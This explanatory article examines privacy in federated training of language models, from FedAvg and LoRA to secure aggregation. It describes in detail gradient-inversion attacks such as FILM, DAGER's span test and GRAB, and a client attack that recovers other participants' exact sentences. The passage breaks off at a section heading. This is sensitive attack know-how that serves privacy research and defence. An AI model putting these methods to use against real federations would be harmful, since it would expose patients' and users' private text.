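# Privacy and accuracy in the collaborative training of language models: does sharing less than full gradients preserve both?

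## What is shared, and what would count as a leak?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into an improved model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and was written with phones in mind. The text people type into their phones would help a language model predict text, but it includes passwords and private messages. The changes that clients send come from this private text, and an attacker can sometimes use them to recover the words.

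Hospitals have a similar problem. Over two million people in the United States developed cancer in 2025, but only a tenth of them were in California, the state with the most cases. For a rare disease, no single hospital may have enough patients to train on. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that pooling the records takes a long series of legal agreements and creates a single store whose failure would expose everybody. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, instead tested federated training, which doesn't pool the records, on a language model with eight billion parameters. They trained it to find medical problems, treatments, tests and drugs in clinical notes, and the relations between them. They simulated the federation, using three collections of notes from different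 institutions to represent three hospitals.

### One round of training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine those probabilities. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A correct token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to this average before dividing by the number of tokens, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per trainable parameter, giving the slope of the loss as that parameter changes. Moving every trainable parameter slightly against its slope lowers the loss.

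Developers first do this on a vast amount of general text, which is called pretraining. The hospitals do fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller collection chosen for a particular job.

At the start of round *t* the server sends out the current model, *w<sub>t</sub>*. Hospital *k* holds *n<sub>k</sub>* of the *n* notes in the federation, and *F<sub>k</sub>* is the average loss on them. In the simplest scheme, one-step gradient sharing, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD, each hospital computes a single gradient and the server takes one step of size η, the learning rate:

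$$g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

The weighted sum equals the gradient over all the notes together, so the new model is the one that a single computer holding all of them would have produced. However, every step requires a round of communication.

Federated averaging (FedAvg) saves rounds by letting each hospital take many steps alone. Hospital *k* repeats *w<sup>k</sup>* ← *w<sup>k</sup>* − η∇*F<sub>k</sub>*(*w<sup>k</sup>*) on small batches of its notes, and the server then averages the finished models:

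$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

A hospital that makes *E* passes over its *n<sub>k</sub>* notes in batches of size *B* takes *E·n<sub>k</sub>/B* steps per round. For example, two passes over 600 notes in batches of four take 300 steps. Taking many steps per round cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the Google team's experiments. With one pass and all the notes in one batch, federated averaging reduces to one-step gradient sharing.

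The two schemes reveal different information to the server. After a single step, the server can subtract the returned model from the one it sent and divide by η to recover the hospital's gradient exactly. After 300 steps, the same calculation gives the sum of 300 gradients, nearly all of them computed at intermediate models that the server never saw. An update is whatever change a client sends, so the term covers both cases.

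An update to the whole eight-billion-parameter model takes about 30 gigabytes per hospital per round. Li and colleagues therefore used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix of size *d* × *l*, the adapter is a product *BA*, where *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *l*. They set the rank *r* to 16. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while its adapter has 131,072. Over the whole model, each hospital sent 41.9 million numbers instead of 8.03 billion, a reduction of 99.48%.

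### A few hospitals, or millions of phones

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In the "cross-silo" setting, 2 to 100 organisations train together. They are nearly always online, and the server can identify each one. In the "cross-device" setting, the clients are up to ten billion phones or other devices. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for each round, and 5% or more of those drop out because of a low battery or a lost connection. A phone may take part only once. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

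Phone keyboards are the most firmly established use of collaborative training. Google has used it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestions, and Apple for Siri and its QuickType keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Japanese-language model for Google's keyboard was trained over 38 days in 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed. Those phones uploaded gradients, but in Google's newer system phones upload encrypted training data to protected hardware instead.

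Work on payment fraud is at an earlier stage. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), from NVIDIA and several large banks, simulated five banks with 200,000 synthetic payments each. Their model was a small neural network that takes transaction records as input, so the study helps show whether federated training is worthwhile but provides almost no evidence on whether text leaks.

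What needs protecting depends on the setting. A phone usually holds one person's text, and its update is combined with thousands of others. A hospital's update draws on many patients' records, and the same hospital takes part in many rounds of training. Hiding which hospital sent an update does little to protect a patient if an attacker can recover the patient's note from it.

### Who is looking

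Plain federated learning has no formal privacy guarantee, as Avent and colleagues state explicitly. They also stress that a system can protect data from one party while exposing it to another, so any privacy claim has to name the observer. Four observers matter here.

| Observer | What it sees | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Every update that clients send, in every round, and the model it sent them | Nothing; it follows the protocol |
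| Malicious server | The same | The model it sends out |
| Another client | The shared model in each round it joins | At most its own update |
| Reader of the finished model | The model's answers, or all its parameters | Nothing in the training |

Most attack research assumes an honest-but-curious server, a label that covers more than the company running the service. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) includes a rogue employee and a hacker among the possible attackers, though an outsider would first have to steal the updates. The server can attack more easily because it chose the pretrained model and knows all its parameters.

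A malicious server can send out parameters chosen to make the clients' updates reveal more about their data. In *No More Guessing* (2026), clients apply whatever parameters they receive without checking them, but the server is not allowed to add layers or change how the model is connected. *TIGER* (2026) excludes this attacker as less realistic, partly because clients who audit the model might notice the manipulation. A hospital's security team could plausibly run such an audit, but a phone's owner could hardly do so.

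How much one client can learn about another depends heavily on how many take part. If only two hospitals train together by plain averaging, each knows its own model and the average. A hospital that also knows the other's share of the notes can solve for the other's model exactly, and so sees what the server sees. With three hospitals, the same algebra gives only a mixture of the other two models.

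Anyone may be able to inspect the finished model. A keyboard model can be installed on hundreds of millions of phones. Most users see only its suggestions, but someone who takes full control of a phone can copy every parameter.

### Measuring a leak

The most direct measure of a leak is the recovery rate, the share of the private text that an attack reproduces, which depends on whether one counts tokens or complete sentences. If the private text is "patient denies chest pain since Tuesday" and each word is one token, an attack that returns "since chest patient Tuesday pain denies" has recovered every token but no complete sentence. An attack that returns "patient denies chest pain since Monday" has also recovered no complete sentence, and only five of the six tokens, but its output is easy to read.

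Researchers capture the difference with ROUGE, a family of scores borrowed from the evaluation of automatic summaries. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest run of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The scrambled version scores 100% on ROUGE-1, zero on ROUGE-2 and 33% on ROUGE-L. The version with the wrong day scores 83%, 80% and 83%. The strictest measure, the share of sentences recovered exactly, is zero for both. A claim of "90% recovered" is therefore close to meaningless unless it names the measure, and an average can hide the full recovery of one patient's note.

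In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The attack in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) is a classifier that outputs yes or no. If half the candidates are members, guessing is right half the time, so only accuracy above 50% counts as a leak. Confirming membership can do harm even when the attack reveals none of the text. For example, if every note in the training set came from an HIV clinic, confirming that a patient's note was included shows that the patient was seen there. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes source inference, in which the attacker tries to find out which participant a record came from.

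All of these measures describe particular attacks, so a recovery rate of zero means only that the attacks that were tried failed, perhaps because their designers did not know about the defence.

### Measuring what the training is worth

A federated model is naturally compared with the model each client could train alone and the one they could train by pooling all their data. Li and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of the model's findings that are correct with the share of true items it finds; a perfect score is 1. In their three-hospital experiment on intensive-care notes, F1 for finding medical terms was 0.775 for training at a single site, 0.803 and 0.809 for their two federated methods, and 0.840 for pooled training. The gain was much larger for relations between terms, where F1 rose from 0.648 for a single site to 0.860 with two hospitals. It was larger still for the simulated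 banks, where Roth and colleagues measured 0.643 for training alone, 0.903 for federated training and 0.925 for pooled training.

Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, would have been useless to the banks. Only about one payment in 200 was fraudulent, so a model that waves every payment through is more than 99% accurate. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this trap by using all four kinds of outcome, true and false positives (*TP*, *FP*) and true and false negatives (*TN*, *FN*):

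$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and guessing scores about 0. Researchers often use it for CoLA, a test in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. When they have no task with right answers, they report the model's loss on text it did not train on.

The remaining drawback is training time, measured by how many rounds pass before the score stops improving. Scores for the simulated banks levelled off within three to five rounds. Comparing only final scores, or scores at a single training length, can miss differences in training time. *Pub2FedIE* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the hospital study, had three simulated clients start from an adapter already trained on public biomedical text. For one of its two models, this raised F1 by 14.8 points (on a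 scale of 100) when each client trained for 30 local steps, but by only 0.8 points with 480 steps. Similarly, a method that sends less may score much worse when training is short but only slightly worse when it is long. Extra rounds also matter for privacy, because each one gives the server another update computed from the same notes.

### Why regulators like it, and what worries them

European policy makers view federated learning favourably. The European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for using health records across borders, is testing a federated model, according to *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*. The fullest regulatory account is *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. EDPS staff wrote it with the Spanish data protection agency. They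 think federated learning fits the principle of data minimisation well, because organisations share parameters rather than records. They add that each organisation keeps control over who uses its data and for what, which makes it easier to hold accountable, and that without a central store, a single breach is very unlikely to expose everyone.

They worry about the updates that clients exchange. An attacker might infer sensitive facts from gradients or weights, or establish that a person's record was in the training set, and needs to breach only the least secure participant. Locally trained models are more exposed than the combined one. They warn organisations not to assume that these updates are anonymous, and ask for a case-by-case assessment.

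They also write that reconstructing the original data "in most cases may not be possible", though they add that success depends on the set-up. That judgement covers every kind of federated learning, and it is too optimistic for language models, since attackers have recovered whole sentences from gradients. Britain's data protection regulator, writing in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), gives organisations a more specific list of attackers to assess: those who observe gradients, follow the model's changes over time, see one client's update, or manipulate the model.

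Adapters already shrink the updates to save bandwidth, but a smaller update does not necessarily reveal less. The hospital model chooses among roughly 128,000 tokens, so one token takes 17 bits to write down, and a note of 800 tokens, the longest that Li and colleagues allowed, takes less than two kilobytes. The adapter update, at 32 bits per number, comes to 168 megabytes, which is enough room for nearly 100,000 such notes. Keeping one number in a hundred would still leave room for almost a thousand. Most of those numbers may reveal nothing usable about any single patient, but a cut of 99.48% does not by itself rule out that the update contains a note. The failure of every attack known today would not rule it out either, because the next attack may be built with the defence in mind. Only a mathematical guarantee covers attacks that nobody has devised yet, and sending fewer numbers does not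 automatically provide one.

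## How can text be recovered from a gradient?

An update is large enough to hold private text, but an attacker still has to extract it. An honest-but-curious server has the model it sent, the gradient the client returned and the public vocabulary. The client computed that gradient by running its text forward through the model and then working backward from the prediction errors, so each layer's part of the gradient depends on what passed through that layer. The simplest target is the gradient of one batch, the group of texts that a client processes in a single step.

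### Finding the words

A language model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's hidden dimension. It takes the vector from the embedding table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, a 2019 model that researchers still use for these experiments, the table has 50,257 rows, and the hidden dimension is 768 in the base version.

If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the token at position *i* and *e<sub>i</sub>* is the vector that the model looked up there, the gradient for the row of token *v* is

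$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_v} = \sum_{i\,:\,s_i=v} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}$$

If a token never occurs, the sum is empty, so its row is exactly zero. The server only has to list the nonzero rows, which it can do for a batch of any size. The list omits a token that appears only at the very end of a text, because the model predicts that token but never takes it as input.

*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents FILM, an attack that starts from the tokens revealed by the embedding gradient. In its worked example, the batch contains "The cat chases the mouse." and a sentence about sleeping dogs. The non-zero rows of the embedding gradient reveal ten tokens, including the full stop, but not how often each occurred or in which sentence. GPT-2 also has an embedding table with a row for each position, and the non-zero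 rows of that table's gradient give the length of the longest sentence. FILM then assembles a sentence from the ten tokens by beam search, which extends several partial sentences one word at a time and keeps those that the model under attack rates most probable. The first result, "The mouse chases the cat.", is fluent but wrong. FILM then reorders phrases and words to find a version that has high probability under the model and would produce a small gradient, and this recovers the original sentence.

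On real text, FILM recovered large parts of one sentence from batches of up to 128 sentences. When Gupta and colleagues applied it repeatedly to a batch of 16, they recovered about a third of the sentences.

The gradient has almost no zero rows in models with tied embeddings, which use the same table to look up the input tokens and to score candidates for the next one. If *h* is the model's internal vector at some position, the score of token *j* is the product of *h* with row *j*, and the loss adds (*p<sub>j</sub>* − *y<sub>j</sub>*)*h* to that row's gradient, where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability the model gave to token *j*, and *y<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if *j* came next and 0 otherwise. The probabilities are never exactly zero, so nearly every row has a nonzero gradient, whether or not its token occurred.

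Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, using gradients that combined 128 short movie-review texts. With Pythia-160M, whose two tables are separate, they found 866 of the 921 tokens and listed no wrong ones. With GPT-2, whose tables are tied, they found 875 of 906, but only about one in five of the tokens on their list was correct, because they had to keep the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients. That list still narrows the search to a twelfth of the vocabulary.

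*Decepticons* (2022) describes a more precise filter for finding tokens. The paper's attack involves a malicious server, but the filter works on any gradient. It takes the logarithm of each row's size and keeps the rows that stand out from the average by a chosen number of standard deviations. Another filter works for models with an output bias, a number added to each token's score. The gradient of token *j*'s bias is the sum of *p<sub>j</sub>* − *y<sub>j</sub>* over all positions, which can be negative only if token *j* actually came next somewhere.

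Gupta and colleagues proposed freezing the embedding table so that clients send no gradient for it. This stopped FILM. It reduced the model's performance only slightly when training started from a public pretrained model, but more when training started from scratch. However, clients still send gradients for all the other layers, which an attacker can use instead.

### Guessing an input and correcting it

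Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that an attacker can work backward from the whole gradient. The attacker makes up a random input *x′* and a random label *y′* (the answer the model should give), computes the gradient they would produce, and measures its distance from the real one. Then it adjusts the made-up data, rather than the model, to shrink that distance:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; \lVert \nabla_W L(x', y') - \nabla_W L(x, y) \rVert^2$$

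Words cannot change gradually, so an attacker recovering text adjusts embedding vectors instead, then replaces each one with the nearest row of the embedding table. Zhu and colleagues tried this on BERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words, using three sentences from a conference website. The attack started from strings of unrelated word fragments. After 20 steps one string contained the words "annual conference", and after 30 steps that sentence, a call for papers, was almost complete.

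Later attempts to recover text often failed, and researchers disagreed about why. Some thought that a gradient alone does not contain enough information to determine the data, but Wang, Lee and Lei (2023) argue against this in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*. Each entry of the gradient gives one equation and each number in the private input is one unknown, so a 30-token sentence in GPT-2 gives about 23,000 unknowns and 137 million equations. Wang and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently wide fully connected networks under mild conditions, a single gradient at randomly chosen parameters identifies the training data, so gradients can leak data even if the model has memorised nothing. Their proof does not cover language models. They also point out that solving the equations is NP-complete in general, even for a single example. No known method solves every case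 efficiently, so an attack may fail only because its search got stuck.

Gradient matching gets stuck easily on text. A picture is still recognisable when its pixels are slightly off, but a word vector that is slightly off may be closest to a different word. Word order is even harder to recover. The model marks order by adding a position vector to each word vector, and Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024) explain in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* that the word vector dominates the sum. Gradient matching therefore tends to find the words but leave them jumbled, and ten words have 3.6 million possible orders.

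TAG (2021) changed the attack's distance measure to give more weight to the layers nearest the text. LAMP (2022) alternated between adjusting the vectors and shuffling the words, and kept the versions that matched the gradient and scored as plausible under a separate language model. *DAGER* (2024) compares both with a newer attack, also called DAGER, on CoLA, whose sentences mostly have four to nine words. The table gives ROUGE-1 and then ROUGE-2, in per cent.

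| Attack | GPT-2, 1 sentence | GPT-2, 8 sentences | BERT, 1 sentence | BERT, 8 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG | 7.0 / 0.5 | 5.3 / 0.4 | 78.9 / 10.3 | 45.9 / 3.9 |
| LAMP | 73.3 / 43.3 | 8.9 / 1.9 | 89.6 / 51.9 | 52.9 / 13.1 |
| DAGER | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 67.8 / 48.8 |

TAG found most of the words in a single sentence from its BERT gradient but very few neighbouring pairs, which shows that word order is hard to recover. LAMP finds more pairs, but on GPT-2 it recovers almost nothing once the gradient averages eight sentences instead of one. From "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night." LAMP returned "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night".

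### The span test

DAGER avoids the search by using a property of linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and BERT, has several in every attention layer, the part that lets each token draw on other tokens. Let *X* be the matrix of inputs, with one row per token in the batch, and let *Y* = *XW* be the output. Let *E* hold the slope of the loss with respect to each entry of *Y*, so that it has one row of errors per token. Then the gradient for the weights is

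$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^\top E$$

Each column of this gradient is a sum of the token vectors, weighted by the errors. The server doesn't know the errors, but it doesn't need them, because every weighted sum of the token vectors lies in their span, the set of all points that can be reached by scaling and adding them. For example, two vectors in three dimensions span a plane if neither is a multiple of the other.

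Suppose a model has hidden dimension three and a vocabulary of four words. The private text consists of the words with vectors *a* = (1, 0, 1) and *b* = (0, 1, 1). The layer has two outputs, with errors (2, −1) for *a* and (1, 3) for *b*:

$$X^\top E = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&3\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The server sees only the matrix on the right. In both of its columns, (2, 1, 3) and (−1, 3, 2), the third number is the sum of the first two, so both lie in the plane *z* = *x* + *y*. The server then checks which words in the vocabulary have vectors in this plane. It finds *a* and *b*, and rules out the other two words, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because their third entries would have to be 2 and 0. It has found the private words without guessing an input or learning the errors.

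The test stops working if the text also contains (1, 1, 0), because the three word vectors then span all of three-dimensional space. If the layer has a third output (attention matrices are usually square) and the three rows of errors are independent, every vector passes, including (0, 0, 1), which the client never used.

In a real model the same thing happens when the number of tokens in the batch reaches the hidden dimension. *DAGER* proves that below that number, if the rows of errors are independent, the gradient's columns span the same space as the token vectors. A random vector then has probability zero of lying in that space. Because computers round numbers, the attack accepts any candidate whose distance from that space is below a small threshold, 10<sup>−5</sup> in the first attention layer. In one batch of 32 texts and 391 tokens, this narrowed GPT-2's 50,257 possible opening tokens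 to fewer than 300. Applying the test again at the second layer left only the 32 correct ones.

The server can also recover the order of the tokens from the second layer's gradient. GPT-2 is a decoder, so each position can draw only on its own token and those before it. The vector that enters the second layer at position four therefore depends only on the first four tokens. The server has the model, so it can compute this vector for any opening. Suppose it has found "patient", "denies", "chest" and "pain". It computes the second-layer vectors for "patient denies", "patient chest" and "patient pain", and keeps the opening whose vector lies in the span of the second layer's gradient. It then tries each word in third place, and continues until no extension passes. The work grows polynomially with the length of the text, whereas testing every possible batch would take exponentially many trials.

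The attack uses no embedding gradients, so freezing the embedding table, which stopped FILM, does not stop it. It also doesn't need labels, sentence lengths, or a language model to judge which text is plausible.

### How much the span test recovers

With GPT-2, DAGER recovered every token of 64 CoLA sentences in the right order. Rotten Tomatoes movie reviews are longer, at 10 to 27 words, and ROUGE-1 fell from 98.0% for 32 reviews to 2.8% for 64 because the larger batches had too many tokens for GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The larger Llama-2 7B leaked more text. Its hidden dimension is 4,096, and its ROUGE-1 scores for batches of 128 were between 98.2% and 99.7% on all three datasets. Near this limit on tokens, the attack can still recover some text by dropping the weakest directions of the gradient. With 128 CoLA sentences in GPT-2, this gave a ROUGE-1 of 30.3%, compared with zero for the strict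 test.

In a separate test, DAGER perfectly recovered court documents cut to 512 tokens, one at a time, from GPT-2's gradients, while LAMP scored 10.1% on ROUGE-1. DAGER has not recovered 128 texts of that length together, and the theory rules this out for Llama-2, because the batch would contain 65,536 tokens, sixteen times the model's hidden dimension. The largest Rotten Tomatoes batches took DAGER about five hours each on one data-centre GPU.

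Most of these experiments trained the model to classify sentences, which gives an attacker less information than ordinary next-token training. Scores with next-token training were also above 99%, just short of perfect because the last token of each text is never an input to the model.

A client's text can still leak when the client trains locally for many steps before sharing its update. At the first attention layer, the input vectors barely change from one local step to the next, so the sum of many gradients is still *X*<sup>⊤</sup> times a single matrix, the sum of the errors. When a client took 40 steps (ten passes over 16 reviews in batches of four), DAGER still reached a ROUGE-1 of 95.4%. A learning rate five times higher moved the model further at each step and lowered the score to 84.2%.

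Training on more text does help protect the client, because the limit counts all the tokens that went into the update. A model of about eight billion parameters, like the one in the hospital study, typically has a hidden dimension of 4,096, so five notes of 800 tokens fit under the limit and six do not. A round of training on 600 such notes would exceed it more than a hundredfold. If the hospital trains an adapter, the adapter's much smaller rank replaces the hidden dimension. Exceeding the limit protects against the span test as DAGER uses it, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. Shrikanth and colleagues have already recovered text past the limit by subtracting the gradient of each sentence they recover and then searching what is left.

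Text is harder to recover from the gradients of encoders like BERT, because every position draws on the whole sentence. The server can't test the opening words without knowing how the sentence ends, so it has to try complete sentences, and DAGER stops at ten million combinations. On batches of eight Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the text it recovered from BERT scored 37.1% on ROUGE-1 and only 11.4% on ROUGE-2.

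*TIGER* replaces the yes-or-no test with a continuous one. It starts from random vectors and adjusts them until they lie as close as possible to the spans from the first 15 layers. With several sentences at once, this alone tends to repeat the same words, because one correct word repeated everywhere also lies in the span. So for encoders the attack also requires the recovered vectors to cover the whole span. On EmbeddingGemma, a recent encoder from Google, it reached a ROUGE-1 of 60% with as many as 16 sequences. The attacker must know the number of sequences and the length of each.

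### Attacking ordinary training

The span test also assumes that the server can reproduce the client's calculations almost exactly. Training often uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's connections at each step to keep the model from fitting its training data too closely. With dropout on, the client's vectors differ from any that the server would compute. Feng and colleagues found that the published code for gradient matching, TAG and LAMP all ran with dropout off. In those attacks, the embeddings were also trained, and the attacker was usually assumed to know the labels and the length of every sentence.

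Their own attack, GRAB, treats the dropout pattern as another unknown. It starts with a random pattern and adjusts it along with the guessed vectors and labels, so that the gradient computed from these guesses can match the real one. After 2,000 steps, it converts the vectors to tokens and reorders them with a beam search, which tries every recovered token at each position and keeps the few arrangements whose gradients match best. The result becomes the starting point for another 2,000 steps, up to five times. The candidate tokens include padding, the filler that evens out text lengths in a batch, so the search can also find where each sentence ends.

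GRAB's best recovery rate, a ROUGE score of 92.9%, came under easier conditions, with dropout off and the embeddings being trained. Feng and colleagues also tested a standard BERT model with 110 million parameters, with dropout on and the embeddings frozen. For single CoLA sentences, GRAB reached 87.7% on ROUGE-1 and 64.3% on ROUGE-2, against 75.9% and 36.4% for the better version of LAMP. Without the step that learns the dropout pattern, GRAB's ROUGE-1 was 76.9%, so most of its lead in finding words came from that step. The beam search contributed to its lead in word order.

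GRAB was also tested without the labels and individual sentence lengths. ROUGE-1 was then 80.7% for batches of two sentences, 71.0% for eight and 53.8% for 32, and ROUGE-2 fell from 53.4% to 30.9%. Withholding only the lengths improved the results for most batch sizes, because the search could then shorten or extend a sentence to fit. The attacker still knew the longest length in the batch, though it could find that by trying a few values. With 128 sentences and dropout still on, ROUGE-1 was 39.7% and ROUGE-2 was 13.6%. GRAB therefore has no sharp limit like DAGER's, but it recovers scattered words and fragments from large batches rather than whole sentences. These results are all for very short texts, and searching for a text as long as a clinical note would be much harder.

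Increasing dropout is not a practical defence. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.4 weakened the attack but also cut the model's Matthews correlation on CoLA from 0.77 to 0, which made the model useless. GRAB still works when the client removes most of the gradient's entries. Its main weakness is that the attacker cannot be sure which parts of the recovered text the client wrote. The span test rejects wrong words because their vectors lie outside the span, but GRAB only finds text whose gradient is close to the real one.

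## Does averaging over many clients hide the text?

Most of the attacks described so far start from one client's update. In a working federation, the server combines updates from many clients, each of which may have trained for many steps on many texts. The attack in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) recovered images from batches of 100 and from updates that covered several local steps. These results are evidence against the view of early supporters of federated learning, quoted in the paper, that the "ephemeral and focused nature" of updates enhances privacy. Those supporters hoped that so much mixing would make any single text impossible to pick out.

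Averaging hides less of the text than one might expect. If each client sends a single gradient, the weighted average is the gradient of all their texts together. Four clients with 32 sentences each produce the same average as one client with all 128, so an attack that can handle 128 sentences from one client can handle the average too. Averaging does mix more tokens together, and the span test fails once the number of tokens reaches the hidden dimension. With the right cryptography, averaging also stops the server from seeing any individual client's update.

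### Adding up updates in secret

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes the original protocol, in which clients hide their updates with random masks that cancel when the server adds the masked updates together.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C each have an update consisting of one number, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, as on a clock with 100 hours. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B share 62, A and C share 17, and B and C share 48.

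| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 62 + 17 | 84 |
| B | 3 | − 62 + 48 | 89 |
| C | 7 | − 17 − 48 | 42 |

The server adds 84, 89 and 42 to get 215, which wraps around to 15, the sum of the three updates. Each number alone looks random and reveals nothing about the hospital that sent it.

A real update contains millions of numbers, so each pair of clients agrees only on a short random seed, from which both generate the same list of masks. Clients must also convert their updates to whole numbers. The system in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), built for recordings of brain activity, wraps around at 2<sup>32</sup> instead of 100.

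If C loses its connection before sending its number, the other two messages add up to 73 instead of 8, because the masks shared with C no longer cancel. To prevent this, each client splits its secret key into shares and gives them to the others in advance. In the three-client example in *LightSecAgg* (2021), any two shares can rebuild a key, so the server can use the shares held by A and B to work out C's masks and remove them.

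With this repair, the server could read C's update if C was only slow and its message arrived after the server had worked out C's masks. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask. For each client, the others help the server remove either the private mask or the paired ones, but never both. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that this protection assumes the server is honest and consistent about which clients dropped out. Removing masks also takes a lot of work in large federations, because the number of pairs grows from three with three clients to 499,500 with a thousand.

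Secure aggregation guarantees that the server learns only what it can infer from the sum of the clients' updates, but the server can infer a great deal if the sum covers only a few short texts. The protocol also doesn't hide the average update from the clients, because each one receives the new model and can subtract the old one from it.

### One client against the rest

In *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data*, Wilson, Yue and colleagues (2024) showed that an ordinary client can exploit this. Their attacker takes part in two consecutive rounds, subtracts one model from the other and searches for images that would have produced the difference, treating all the clients as one big client. They tested the attack with two, four and eight clients, each of which trained on 16 images for three steps. The images became noisier as clients were added but were still recognisable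 with eight. The attack was also less effective with larger batches. More local steps weakened it when there were many clients, because the clients' models drift apart during training and treating them as one client becomes less accurate.

Shrikanth and colleagues did the same for text in November 2026, and were the first to recover exact sentences from other clients. Their attacker also follows the protocol. It knows the number of clients *c*, the learning rate η and its own gradient *g*<sub>own</sub>, so it can compute the average gradient *G* and remove its own share:

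$$G = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}}{\eta}, \qquad R_0 = \frac{c\,G - g_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

What remains, *R*<sub>0</sub>, is the average gradient of the other clients. The attacker then works in a loop.

The attack first lists the tokens that occur in the other clients' texts, using the non-zero rows of the embedding gradient. To propose sentences, it uses the gradient of the output table, the part of the model that scores candidates for the next token. In this gradient, the row for each token contains the model's internal vector from every position where that token came next. To extend the opening "patient denies chest", the attacker runs those words through the model to get the internal vector, then looks for a token whose row points in a similar direction. If "pain" followed those words in somebody's note, the row for "pain" contains exactly that vector, mixed with others. A small bonus for fluent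 text helps to separate right continuations from wrong ones. In the main test, dropping the bonus cut the number of recovered sentences from 100 to 48, and dropping the comparison with the gradient cut it to zero.

Most proposed sentences are wrong, so the attacker checks each one. It computes the gradient the sentence would produce by itself. If the sentence was in the training data, *R*<sub>0</sub> must contain that gradient, shrunk by the averaging to some scale β. The attacker estimates β separately from the embedding row of each distinct token. If a token also occurs in other sentences, they contribute to its row and distort the estimate, but tokens found only in this sentence should agree. The attacker accepts a sentence if at least three tokens fit and their scales nearly match. One of them must be near the end, so that the attacker doesn't mistake the opening of a sentence for the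 whole.

Finally, it subtracts every accepted sentence *x* from the average:

$$R = R_0 - \sum_{x} \beta_x \nabla L(x)$$

It then starts again with *R*. Words that were shared between an accepted sentence and a hidden one now belong only to the hidden one, so the next pass can verify sentences that failed before. The loop stops when a pass finds nothing new.

The check has a second part, which explains how the attack gets past the hidden dimension. In most language models, each layer runs attention first and then passes the result to a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately. The models that Shrikanth and colleagues targeted run the two side by side on the same input. In the first layer, the feed-forward network's internal activations therefore depend only on the token at that position, and the attacker can compute them for any token. If *a<sub>v</sub>* is the list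 of activations for token *v*, the gradient of the network's output weights is

$$G_{\text{ff}} = \sum_v d_v\, a_v^\top$$

Here *d<sub>v</sub>* is the sum of the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer's output at every position where *v* occurs. The attacker knows everything else in this equation and can solve for the *d<sub>v</sub>* as long as the number of distinct tokens doesn't exceed the network's width. In the main test, the sentences contained up to 2,048 tokens but only 921 distinct ones, which is more than Pythia-160M's hidden dimension of 768 but well below its feed-forward width of 3,072. The attacker then requires each candidate sentence to match the *d<sub>v</sub>* at the same scale β.

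### How many sentences it recovers

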